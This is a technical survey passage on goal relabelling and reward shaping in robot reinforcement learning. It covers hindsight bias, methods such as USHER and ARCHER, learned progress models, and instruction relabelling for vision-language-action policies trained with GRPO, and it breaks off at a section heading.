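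Plappert and colleagues gave two reasons why HER did better with sparse rewards. First, the critic is easier to train because it only has to separate success from failure, not reproduce a complicated function of distances and angles. Second, a dense reward pushes the policy towards one particular strategy. When a robot hand has to turn an object to a given angle, it may be best to get a proper grip first, but a distance reward favours turning it straight away. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

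OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, which announced the new tasks, made the sparse reward the default and encouraged everyone to use it, on the grounds that it is more realistic for robots. Later researchers who followed this advice compared versions of HER with each other, so their results provide little evidence about shaping.

*Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021) later applied potential-based shaping to the Fetch pick-and-place task. It kept the reward of −1 per step and compared several shaping methods with plain DDPG, but not with HER. It used only one goal, on the grounds that potential-based shaping does not cover tasks with many goals. This restriction seems unnecessary, because a designer can treat the goal, which stays the same throughout an attempt, as part of the state and use a potential that depends on it.

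### Escaping a misleading distance

Like the Fetch arm that would not touch the box, agents in other tasks have learned to avoid actions they needed to succeed. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to reproduce a pattern on a 13-by-13 grid by moving around and switching pixels on and off. Early in training, switching on a pixel at random usually made the pattern worse, so the agent soon stopped switching pixels. In a construction task in the video game Minecraft, an agent with a similar reward stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 attempts.

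Unlike the distance rewards of 2017, theirs gave 1 for reaching the goal and subtracted a penalty for the remaining distance only if the attempt failed, so reaching the goal was still the best possible outcome. A mismatch between the reward and the test of success therefore cannot explain these failures. The agents settled on a local optimum, meaning behaviour that was better than anything similar to it but much worse than the best.

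Trott and colleagues proposed a remedy called Sibling Rivalry. The agent makes two attempts from the same start at the same goal. If an attempt fails, its reward is

min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to where the other attempt ended)

If both attempts end at the same dead end, 4 metres from the goal, each receives a reward of −4. If one instead ends 6 metres from the goal but 5 metres from the dead end, it receives −1. The agent therefore gets a higher reward for moving away from the place where attempts tend to get stuck, even if it ends up further from the goal. The method also usually leaves the closer attempt out of training unless it succeeded, so that the agent does not learn to repeat a near miss. As the agent learns to reach the goal, the reward becomes the ordinary success reward.

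In a maze where the direct route was a dead end, the plain distance reward never led the agent to the goal. HER succeeded in one of five runs, and Sibling Rivalry in all five. On the pixel grid, HER and Sibling Rivalry learned the task. A deep Q-network with a distance reward also learned it, but only gradually. The Q-network kept making some random moves, so it could not stop switching pixels completely. An agent's failure to touch things thus depends on how it explores as well as on the reward.

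Sibling Rivalry works only if the program can repeat a starting position, and its success in the hardest mazes depended on a carefully chosen setting for when to include the closer attempt. The experiments did not include the Fetch arm.

Better exploration can also improve HER's results. In *Competitive Experience Replay*, Liu, Trott and colleagues (2019) trained two agents side by side and penalised one for visiting states that the other had visited. Adding this method to HER on 12 of the robot tasks released in 2018 improved results wherever HER alone was not already close to its maximum.

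### Results from 2025 and 2026

The task that needed a recorded grasp in 2017 is now close to solved. Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026), in *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, report a success rate of about 97 per cent on Fetch pick-and-place for HER combined with soft actor-critic, a newer off-policy algorithm. They counted an attempt as a success only if the block ended within 2 cm of the target, a region with about a fortieth of the volume allowed by the 7 cm threshold used in 2017. *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) still uses 7 cm, and 20 cm for sliding, so success rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

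Success rates have little room left to improve, so researchers now try to reduce how much practice the arm needs. Oswald and colleagues wrote a rule that allows the gripper to close only when its fingers are open and it has reached the block. With this rule built into training, the arm reached a high success rate about twice as fast. The rule adds knowledge about grasping without changing the reward or the goal. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, use the agent's own data instead. They argue that relabelling alone leaves much of the recorded experience unused. In addition to relabelling, they train the policy to stay close to actions it would take for other goals it has visited.

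On reaching tasks, where the arm only has to move itself, shaping compares better with HER. In *RoboBallet*, Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) trained up to eight robot arms to share 40 reaching tasks among obstacles. After a failed attempt, their version of HER moved some of the tasks to places the arms had passed through. They found that it performed about as well as a well-tuned shaped reward, and they chose it because it was simpler. This comparison is fairer than the 2017 one because the shaped reward was tuned, but the paper gives no figures for it.

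Recent evidence also suggests that a plain distance reward can help with reaching. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) presents a new learning method that far outscored an older one on two reaching tasks with a simulated Jaco arm. The gap became 3.6 times smaller when the older method trained on minus the distance to the target instead of a sparse reward, even though the test still used the original tasks. In reaching, every movement changes the arm's distance from the target, and there is no box for the arm to avoid.

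Designers who use dense rewards for handling objects still write them stage by stage. *Support2Sim* (2026) describes a reward that rises as the arm approaches an object, aligns with it, grasps it, lifts it, carries it over the goal and lets go. Closing the gripper earns a reward only near the right place and with the object between the fingers, so the arm cannot collect it by closing an empty gripper. The arm is trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, whereas HER requires an off-policy one. Plappert and colleagues listed combining HER with PPO as an open problem in 2018.

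## Random outcomes and untouched objects: where relabelling fails

The rewards in a relabelled record are correct, but the program chooses the new goal after seeing how the attempt ended. So if an action can have more than one outcome, the relabelled records exaggerate how often it succeeds. This is called hindsight bias, a term also used for people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it.

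### A gamble that looks better in hindsight

Suppose an agent has two ways to reach a goal g. A risky action reaches g in one step in 20 of 100 tries and otherwise drops the agent into a pit, which ends the attempt. A safe route always reaches g on the eighth step. The reward is 1 for reaching g and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The safe route is worth 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 and the risky action 0.20, so the agent should take the safe route.

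The agent tries the risky action 100 times, always aiming for g, and the program relabels each try with the place where it ended. The copies of the 20 successful tries have g as their goal again, so they add 20 successes to the records for g. The copies of the other 80 have the pit as their goal and add nothing to the records for g. One copy of each try therefore raises the estimate from 20/100 to 40/120, and further copies raise it more:

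| Copies of each try | Records with goal g | Successes | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 120 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 140 | 60 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 160 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 180 | 100 | 0.56 |

With three or more copies, the agent prefers the gamble. The estimate for the safe route stays at 0.48, because that route always arrives and its copies only repeat correct information. More practice does not help either, since the proportions in the table stay the same. In general, k copies turn a success rate of p into an estimate of

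p(1 + k) / (1 + kp)

With eight copies, the agent would choose a gamble that succeeds only one time in ten.

The calculation assumes that the agent stores its values in a table and shares nothing between goals. With a neural network, the error could be larger or smaller.

### Why certain outcomes remove the bias

In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) showed how to make HER fail on any task with a finite number of states and many goals. They added one action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. They proved that HER's estimates, once settled, are too high for this action, for every goal and from every state in which the agent can still move. In their experiment, the agent learned to choose this action every time.

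The error can be much larger than in the gamble. Suppose there are 100 states, each a possible goal, and the agent tries the freezing action 10,000 times, 100 times for each goal. On average, only one of the 100 tries aimed at a given goal ends there, but 100 of the 10,000 tries do. Relabelling makes four copies of each of those 100, which adds 400 successes for that goal. The agent therefore estimates its chance of success as 401/500, or about 80 per cent, when the true chance is 1 per cent.

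Blier and Ollivier also proved that HER is unbiased if the environment is deterministic and every target is reachable from every starting state. In such an environment, taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Every record of that step with goal g therefore has the same reward and next state, whether it is an original or a copy. Extra copies give the step more weight in training but do not change what the agent learns from it.

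This helps to explain why HER works well on simulated robots, whose physics is usually deterministic. It may work less well on physical robots, where outcomes can depend on things the agent cannot observe, such as a gust of wind or the weight of a box, and so appear random to the agent.

One way to avoid the bias is to choose goals without looking at the outcome. If the program copied all 100 risky tries with g as the goal, including the 80 that ended in the pit, it would have 200 records with 40 successes, and the estimate would stay at 0.20. Updating every goal after every step, as Kaelbling proposed in 1993, also avoids the bias, but it can be slow. With the 512 goals of *Craftax*, Matthews and colleagues found that making 512 copies of each step was 264 times slower than using their all-goals network. The network ran only 34 per cent slower than learning about one goal at a time, but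 it needs a list of goals short enough for it to have an output for each.

Choosing a few goals at random takes less computation, but the agent rarely sees a success. If a goal is a point in n dimensions and the agent must come within a distance ε of it, the chance of doing so by luck is proportional to εⁿ. In six dimensions, halving ε makes a lucky success 64 times less likely, and in Blier and Ollivier's tests ordinary learning without relabelling no longer worked.

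They therefore proposed a method that can learn without the agent having to reach its goal by chance. It draws a goal independently of the outcome and makes an ordinary update for it, but with no reward. It also calculates the effect of the reward directly, by raising the value of whichever goal the agent's current state achieves. The method is unbiased even when outcomes are random, but its updates vary more than HER's, so learning is less steady.

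### Paying more for relabelled successes

In an earlier paper, *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) attribute the problem to a different part of relabelling, the pairing of a new goal with an action that the agent chose for the old one. They make rewards higher in relabelled copies than in original records, which pushes the policy towards the recorded actions. For example, if each failed step has a reward of −1 in the original record, it might have a reward of −0.5 in the copy.

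They tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, an arm with two joints had to place its tip on a target. In the other, a finger had to flick a spinner so that the spinner's tip stopped at a target. ARCHER learned faster than HER on both, and reversing the weights made learning slower. The pattern was the same when the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. HER caught up later in some experiments.

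ARCHER would not stop the agent from gambling. Suppose the program makes four copies and doubles the reward for success in each. The estimate for the risky action becomes (20 × 1 + 80 × 2)/180 = 1.0. The successes on the safe route also have four copies for every original, so its value rises from 0.48 to 0.86. Both values grow by a factor of 1.8, so the risky action still has the higher estimate.

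The mismatch that Lanka and Wu describe does not bias Q-learning, which is off-policy. If their simulated tasks were deterministic, there was no hindsight bias to correct, and the faster learning probably had another cause.

The mismatch does matter for rules that learn from several recorded steps at once, because the later actions were also chosen for the old goal. Wu and Chen studied this problem with up to ten steps in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using only deterministic environments to keep hindsight bias out of the results. They argue that the mismatch can help when the recorded actions are better than those the agent would now choose. An exact correction over a whole attempt multiplies one probability ratio per step. Over long robot attempts, that product shrinks towards zero or grows extremely large, so *Learning from Hindsight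 for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts a small bias instead.

### Weighting the records

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) corrects directly for the way relabelling selects outcomes. The paper calls this survivorship bias, because the relabelled records for a goal contain only attempts that reached it. USHER's value network takes two goals as inputs, the one the policy pursues and the one that determines the reward, and relabelling changes only the second.

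Bayes' rule shows how relabelling distorts the outcomes. Let P(g | s, a) be the chance that HER will later pick g as a new goal, given that the agent took action a in state s. Let P(g | s′) be the same chance once the next state s′ is known. (Both also depend on the goal the policy pursues and the number of steps left.) Among the copies with goal g, the next state s′ then occurs with probability

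P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

In the gamble, g always becomes the new goal if the agent reaches it and never does if the agent falls into the pit. Before the outcome is known, the chance that g will become the new goal is 0.2. The formula therefore multiplies the frequency of success by 1/0.2 = 5, raising it from 20 per cent to 100 per cent, and multiplies the frequency of falling into the pit by 0.

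Dividing by this ratio would undo the distortion if the copies included every outcome, but no weight can restore the pit when it never appears. Schramm and colleagues therefore draw some of the goals at random, independently of the outcome. If these make up a share α of the records, the next state s′ occurs with probability

P(s′ | s, a) × [ α + (1 − α) P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a) ]

The correct weight is 1 divided by the bracket:

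W = P(g | s, a) / [ α P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) P(g | s′) ]

With α = 0.5, the gamble works out like this:

| Outcome | True frequency | Frequency in the mixed records | Weight | Frequency after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Pit | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

A small α keeps more of the relabelled successes, but the few records of failure then need very large weights. With α = 0.01, the pit appears in only 0.8 per cent of the records and each has a weight of 100, so the estimate depends heavily on a few records. Schramm and colleagues limited the weights to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c, and found that c of about 0.3 worked best. The limits bring back some of the bias. With c = 0.3, the weights in the table above would become 0.77 and 1.3, and the estimate would be 0.47 instead of 0.20. With c = 1, the estimate would be 0.27. Schramm and colleagues considered the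 bias from the limits negligible in most of their environments when c was greater than 1.

The agent does not know the probabilities in W, so the network has to learn them too. The method needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER, although in these experiments simulating the robots usually took longer than training the network.

Schramm and colleagues compared USHER with HER on tasks with random outcomes:

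| Task | What was random | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid | a risky area stopped the robot 75% of the time | took the short, risky path | took the long, safe path |
| Moving with a freezing action | where the freezing action led | always froze | learned to reach the goal |
| Driving through a traffic light | the light's starting colour | ran the red light | waited |
| Throwing a ball | wind on half of the attempts | 55% success | 75% success |
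| Driving a wheeled robot in simulation | whether the short path was open | about 50% success | nearly 100% success |

On three Fetch tasks without random outcomes, USHER did about as well as HER, as one would expect from Blier and Ollivier's theorem. On the task with the freezing action, an actor-critic version of their method performed poorly because its estimates varied too much.

The evidence from a physical robot is much weaker. The team worked out the wheeled robot's actions in simulation and then replayed them on the robot itself. USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and HER 4 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

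USHER's proof also assumes that the agent can observe everything that affects the next state. The wind in the throwing task broke this assumption, because it stayed the same throughout an attempt and the agent could not observe it. USHER still did better than HER there, but it underestimated its own rewards.

In a continuous space, a relabelled goal almost never exactly equals the original. Schramm and colleagues show that relabelling then leaves the correct values for the original goals unchanged, provided the learner keeps the policy's goal and the reward's goal separate. A network can still reintroduce the bias, because it gives similar values to similar goals. The table in the worked case exaggerates one part of the problem, since its copies have exactly the same goal as the originals.

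### Arriving at the goal and falling over

A related error can occur without any randomness. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, studied contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to tell the states an agent reached after an action from states reached in other attempts. The program picks a later state as the new goal, and a state h steps ahead has probability (1 − γ)γʰ⁻¹. If the robot falls after L steps, only the states before the fall are available. Together they account for a share of

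1 − γᴸ

of the total probability. With γ = 0.99, this share is about 0.10 for a robot that falls after 10 steps and 0.99 for one that stays up for 500.

The standard method rescales both shares to 1. A robot that reaches the goal and immediately falls can therefore score as well as one that reaches it and stays there. Li and colleagues restore the missing share by giving attempts that end early less weight when training the critic, and by adding the logarithm of the expected share to the score that the policy is trained to maximise. A small extra network estimates this share from a signal that shows only whether the robot has failed.

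Robots trained with the corrected method survived longer on average in all 12 simulated tasks. On one task with a humanoid robot, the time spent at the goal rose from 22 to 266 of 1,000 steps. On another, which had pits to avoid, it rose from 8 to 474. The robots were more likely to reach the goal at least once in seven tasks and less likely in five, so part of the gain came from staying at the goal after arriving. Li and colleagues had made the walking tasks harder than usual by reducing friction and, for the humanoids, weakening some of the joints, so a correction for falling had more room to help.

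In a separate test with smaller networks, nearly all the improvement came from the term added to the policy's score. That term raised the time at the goal from 14 to 289 steps, whereas weighting the attempts alone raised it to 28. The corrections added 2.8 per cent to the training time.

### When the box never moves

In the pushing task, each new goal is a place the box reached. If the arm never touches the box, every new goal is where the box started. Every step in the relabelled copies then earns a reward of 0, whatever the arm did, and every step in the original record earns −1. Neither set of rewards gives the agent a reason to prefer one movement to another. Andrychowicz and colleagues discarded starting positions that already satisfied the goal, but relabelling these episodes puts such cases back into the training data.

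An occasional touch may add few useful goals. Suppose the arm first moves the box on step 40 of 50. For the arm's first action, only 11 of the 50 later box positions differ from the starting position, so about four in five of the goals drawn from them still show an unmoved box. If the box then stays put, later steps have only its new position as a goal, which again gives the same reward for every movement. For lifting, even frequent touches may not be enough, because a box that slides around the table never reaches a goal in the air. Starting some attempts with the box already in the gripper solved this in 2017.

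A more detailed goal can hide the problem. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) used a simplified pushing task in which the goal specified the positions of both the arm and a puck. Even when an attempt doesn't move the puck, relabelling produces new goals with the arm in different places, so the agent can become good at moving its arm without learning to push. Of the methods they tested, only their own reliably learned the task. It treats each attempt as an example of how to reach the relabelled goal and, if the attempt ended far from the original goal, also as an example of what not to do when pursuing that goal.

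Their comparison with HER on this task is not entirely fair, because they gave HER a reward based on distance, and it had also done worse with such a reward in the earlier Fetch experiments. In their runs, HER with DDPG also failed to learn the standard Fetch pushing task. One possible explanation is that the arm rarely touched the box, but HER with DDPG had learned to push in 2017 and 2018, so other details of the set-up must matter too.

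A simpler experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how relabelling can keep an agent stuck. They briefly trained an agent to move right, then gave it goals in every direction. Relabelling turned its rightward trips into successes at goals on the right. These records were accurate but gave no information about moving left. A deep Q-network with HER never recovered from the initial habit, while their own method almost did.

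Detailed goals can also make success needlessly strict. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) examines relabelling with the robot's complete state as the new goal, which means that to succeed again the robot has to reproduce its joint positions and velocities as well as the object's position. In one recording, the estimated distance to the goal stayed near its maximum even as a cube reached its target. Relabelling with sets of states that share only some features raised average success on handling objects from 24.5 to 55.0 per cent. Using exactly the features that the official test measured gave 60.6 per cent, but required knowing the test in advance.

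### Goals far from anything reached

An agent may reach many different states without getting close to the goals that matter. Lyu and Sato (2024), in *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments*, point out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance. An agent using HER then learns only from failed attempts.

In a corridor with the goal 30 cells away, 30 random steps leave the agent an average of about four cells from its starting point. Relabelling teaches it to reach those nearby cells. To reach the goal, it must generalise the rule "keep going forward" to cells it has never visited, which is easy in a corridor. In a maze, the same rule may lead into a dead end, as in the maze where HER succeeded in only one of five runs.

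Lyu and Sato create extra training data from each attempt by reversing its steps. If moving east takes the agent from one cell to the next, moving west takes it back, so the program can add the return trip without the agent making it. This improved learning in several mazes, especially symmetrical ones. The method requires that the agent can undo its actions and that the program can calculate the reverse of each one, so a robot that has knocked a cup off a table cannot use it to learn how to put the cup back.

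Another approach is to assign only goals that the agent has already achieved at least once, as Matthews and colleagues did in *Craftax*. Most attempts still failed. One of the goals was to hold a single piece of coal, and an ordinary goal-conditioned network trained alone never learned it. When the network that updates every goal was trained alongside it, that network soon learned to get coal some of the time, and its successes gave the ordinary network examples to learn from. The agent still had to achieve each goal by accident first, so the method does not help with a goal that no attempt has reached.

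### Conditions on the route

In some tasks, success depends on how the agent reaches its destination. Suppose a robot has to carry a cup to a table without crossing a wet floor. If 100 attempts end at the table but 90 of them cross the wet floor, relabelling with the final position records all 100 as successes, because the final position is the same either way.

The designer can repair this by adding a marker to the state to record whether the robot has crossed the wet floor, and including that marker in the goal. Then only the 10 dry trips count as successes at "the table, without crossing". The grid with numbered flags needed a similar addition to the state. The marker does not make the rule easier to obey, and if every attempt crosses the wet floor, relabelling gives the robot no example of how to avoid it.

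Costs are easier to handle when the program only has to add them up. If each step uses energy, the program can subtract the recorded energy from the reward under any goal. A limit on total energy is harder, because the state must include how much the robot has already used. Li and colleagues note that their correction does not cover costs or unsafe events that do not end the attempt. Other methods for safe learning usually limit the expected total cost, which must be measured separately.

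A single position also doesn't show whether an object will stay at its goal. Wu and Chen give the example of an object sliding through its target at speed. They count an attempt as successful only if the object is at the target when the attempt ends. Relabelling can mark the moment the object passes through as a success, so the agent also has to learn from the following steps, when the object leaves the target and the reward returns to −1. If the program ended the relabelled attempt as soon as the object arrived, the agent wouldn't see those steps and would have no reason to slow the object down.

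### Wrong estimates and wrong rewards

Shaping can also make the agent prefer the gamble. Suppose that, in the same example, the designer uses no relabelling but adds a bonus of 1 the first time the agent comes within one cell of the goal. The pit is next to the goal, so the risky action earns the bonus on every try, and its value is 0.20 + 1 = 1.20. The safe route earns the bonus on its seventh step, so its value is lower, at 0.9⁷ + 0.9⁶ ≈ 1.01.

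These values are correct for the reward the designer wrote, whereas with relabelling the reward was right and the estimate of 0.56 was wrong. More practice would fix neither problem. Relabelling needs fewer copies or a correction such as USHER's. Shaping needs either a bonus below about 0.59 or a potential-based bonus, for which the potential must be zero in the pit because the attempt ends there.

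A designer can tell the two errors apart by comparing the agent's estimates with the returns it gets. After relabelling with four copies, the agent's estimate for the risky action is 0.56, but the average return is 0.20. With the bonus, both are 1.20, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error. To find it, the designer would have to look at the success rate, which is 20 per cent in both cases.

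## Robots that follow instructions: progress scores against relabelled instructions

The Fetch arm received its goal as three coordinates, so a program could measure how far the box was from the target and record where it ended up. Many robots now receive their goals as sentences. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the green container in the bowl", and outputs movements. Developers usually train it to imitate demonstrations by people steering the robot, then improve it by reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

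When goals are sentences, a program can no longer directly calculate how close the robot is to its goal or which instruction a failed attempt satisfied. A camera image contains no number for closeness to "put the green container in the bowl". The distance between the container and the bowl might do, but the program would have to find both objects in the image, and it would need a different formula for "close the microwave". The result of a failed attempt can also match many instructions. If the robot drops a roll of tape into the bowl, for example, both "put the tape in the bowl" and "move the tape" fit.

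A test written by the simulator's designer, or a person watching the robot, can usually determine whether the robot completed the commanded task. These checks do not cover partial success or other tasks. Shaping therefore now relies on a learned model that scores progress, and relabelling relies on one that describes what the robot did.

### When every attempt in a group fails

A common algorithm for this second stage of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which originated in work on mathematical reasoning in language models. The policy makes several attempts, called rollouts, at the same instruction. GRPO then gives rollout i an advantage, which compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

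Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + δ)

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those in rollouts with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose one rollout in a group of eight succeeds and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the group. About one group in three contains at least one success if the policy succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and one in 13 if it succeeds 1 per cent of the time.

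When every rollout fails and receives the same reward, a progress score could distinguish between them by giving some failures more credit than others, and relabelling could do so by finding an instruction that some of the rollouts did satisfy.

### Learning progress from video

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a general progress model of the same name, trained on more than a million recordings of robots and people handling objects. The model is based on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It takes an instruction and frames from a video, and for each frame it estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and whether it is complete.

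In a successful demonstration, frame t of a video with T frames is labelled with a progress of t/T. This is crude, since the task counts as half done at the halfway point even if the robot has only lined up a grasp, but it requires no human scoring. The rule does not work for failures, in which progress can rise and fall. To learn from those, Robometer is given an instruction and two videos and trained to pick the video that carries out the instruction better.

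The comparisons are of three kinds. Some pair a success with a failure at the same task. Others pair a video of the right task with a video of a different task, and the second video's progress is labelled 0 throughout. The rest pair a successful video with a version in which part of it runs backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. Removing the reversed videos reduced the model's performance most.

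Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They also trained versions without some of the data:

| Training | Correlation between score and time in successful videos | Ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts | Gap between final scores of successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
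| Plus comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking measure is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an order unrelated to the correct one. If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means about 82 per cent of pairs are in the right order.

The version trained only on progress labels tracks successful videos almost as well as the others, but it gives failures nearly the same final score as successes. A model can learn that scores should rise during a video without learning what success looks like. A designer choosing a progress model should therefore test it on failures, because an inexperienced robot will mostly fail. Even with the full model's gap of 0.32, failed attempts could still earn a large reward.

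On two simulated tasks, a smaller version of Robometer trained only on simulated data made learning two to four times as sample-efficient as it was with a sparse reward. The researchers had chosen tasks that an agent with a sparse reward eventually solves almost every time, so the result doesn't show whether Robometer helps on tasks where such an agent never succeeds.

On a physical arm told to put a bowl on a table, 45 minutes of training with Robometer's progress scores raised success from 20 to 85 per cent. With RoboReward, another model that often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object, success reached 55 per cent. Robometer also decided when an attempt had succeeded and should end, and no policy in this test was trained on a person's judgement of success. The test therefore does not separate the benefit of graded progress scores from the benefit of recognising success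 correctly.

The wording of the instruction also affects the score. When Robometer scored a recording of a robot making coffee, its scores stalled and sometimes fell with the instruction "make coffee", but rose throughout when the instruction listed the steps in detail. Robometer also has no touch data to show whether a grip is secure, so it may not detect a failing grasp until the object visibly slips.

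### Turning a progress estimate into a potential

A robot rewarded for its progress score on every step may collect more reward by holding the container above the bowl for ever than by dropping it in, which is the same problem that the bonus caused in the corridor. Two methods published in 2026 avoid this problem by using a model's estimate as a potential.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had the language model GPT-4o write a short program for each task. The program divides the task into subtasks and works out from the state which one the robot is on. Its progress score is the number of completed subtasks plus the completed fraction of the current one. The robot's reward is

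γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus if the task is complete

where Φ is the progress score. The policy also receives a description of the current subtask.

The paper includes one of these programs, for picking up an object and carrying it to a goal, with two serious faults. First, it measures progress in grasping by the height of the gripper, not the height of the object. An empty gripper 30 cm above the object scores about 1.7, while one positioned around the object scores about 1.1, so the score falls as the gripper comes down to grasp it. Second, the score approaches 3 as the object nears the goal but drops to 1 when the object arrives.

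If this score were used as the reward on every step, the robot would receive nearly three times as much reward for stopping just short of the goal as for finishing. Zhang and colleagues used raw progress as the reward in one of their experiments. The total reward kept rising, while the success rate rose at first and then fell. Faults like those in the printed program would produce this pattern, although that run may have used different code.

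Using the same faulty score as a potential does not change the best policy in a task that never ends. It could still slow learning, because the step that completes the task gets a shaping reward of nearly −2. Unless the success bonus outweighs this, the robot's first success brings a net penalty.

The claim that the method preserves the optimal policy is incomplete. When attempts end, the final potential must be set to zero, but the paper's theorem, which repeats the 1999 proof, does not state this rule. Suppose the rule is not applied and the learner treats a time limit as a real end. A robot that stops just short of the goal then ends with a potential of nearly 3, while one that reaches it ends with a potential of 1. Finishing on the last step is therefore better only if the bonus for finishing is more than about 2.

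It nevertheless worked well in simulation. On two tasks, removing an object from a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the other methods succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time. The programs need the exact positions of the gripper and objects, which are available from a simulator but not from a camera.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, by Müller and Kudenko, builds its potential from images. A small vision-language model sees two images and a description of the goal, and says which image is closer to it. A second network learns a score r for each image so that

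probability of preferring image 1 = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

matches the model's answers. The potential is 0.9 × σ(r), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and it is zero in terminal states. The factor of 0.9 keeps it below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, as the two researchers recommended in 2025.

This method meets the conditions for invariance more fully. Its potential depends only on the state (as seen by a fixed camera), stays within fixed bounds, and follows the required rule for episode endings. The potential changes as the network learns, but the program recalculates every stored reward after each change, so all the stored steps use the same version. This avoids the replay error that Bahrpeyma describes.

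Such a guarantee is useful when the models' labels are unreliable. On seven simulated tasks, the vision-language models chose the right image between 48 and 75 per cent of the time, and always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5 per cent. One model chose the second image in at least 80 per cent of comparisons. Shaping still sped up learning on the five tasks where the labels were better than chance. An earlier method, which adds the learned score directly to the reward, interfered with learning on three of those five.

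Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set. Learning became clearly faster at 60 per cent accuracy. With every label wrong, the agent at first learned more slowly than with the sparse reward alone, but it still learned the task and eventually did better. They suggest that even misleading shaping made the arm explore more.

Neither method uses GRPO, and a correct potential would do little to help the form of GRPO described above. If all the rollouts in a group start from the same state and the final potential is zero, their shaping rewards add up to the same total, −Φ(s₀). That total cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a group in which every rollout fails still provides no learning signal. A score that gives failed rollouts different totals must break one of the conditions for invariance.

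### Relabelling the instruction

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, a July 2026 preprint by Iris Xu and colleagues at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, applies relabelling to GRPO. It has to use a vision-language model to infer from a video which goal an attempt reached, whereas HER could calculate that goal.

The program relabels a group when its mean reward is below 0.8. It picks one failed rollout at random and gives the model its video and a list of the objects in the scene. If the robot did not touch anything, the model outputs "Nothing" and the program discards the label. Otherwise the model writes a short instruction describing what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl".

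The model then judges every rollout in the group against this new instruction. It gives 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it cannot tell. Suppose all eight rollouts failed to put the green container in the bowl, but three of them put the tape there and a fourth is unclear:

| Outcome for "put the tape in the bowl" | Rollouts | Original reward | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
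| Success | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Failure | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.94 |

The policy can now learn from the group. All eight rollouts must share the same instruction because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group. If each rollout received its own accurate description, all eight would count as successes and every advantage would again be 0. Judging the whole group against the new instruction also adds failures to the data, which should reduce hindsight bias, though the program still chooses the instruction after seeing one rollout's outcome.

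The original group stays in training with its rewards unchanged. The program adds the relabelled group as an extra term, capped so that a few bad labels can't dominate an update. A mistaken label can therefore teach the robot the wrong meaning of "put the tape in the bowl", but unlike a mistaken progress score, it does not change the reward for the commanded task, which involves the green container.

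### Correcting for the old instruction

The robot chose its actions while following the old instruction g, but training now treats them as responses to the new instruction g′. An exact correction multiplies one ratio for each step up to the current one:

π(a | o, g′) / π(a | o, g)

Here o is the camera image and a is the action. The ratio compares how likely the action is under the two instructions. If each ratio is 0.94, the product over 100 steps is about 0.002.

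In the team's rollouts, the median product was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and 16.6 per cent of the products were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The largest tenth of them carried 68.7 per cent of the total weight, so a few steps would have dominated training. Both the exact correction and a version that rescaled the weights did worse than GRPO without relabelling.

Learning from Hindsight keeps only the ratio for the current step. This corrects for the choice of action but ignores that a robot following g′ from the start might never have reached the same position. The team argues that the resulting bias is small when the two instructions call for similar actions, and reports a median single-step ratio of 0.94. But the tiny products indicate that the two policies can differ greatly over a whole attempt, so the success of training with this shortcut is better evidence for it than the median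 ratio.

### Six training steps against about thirty

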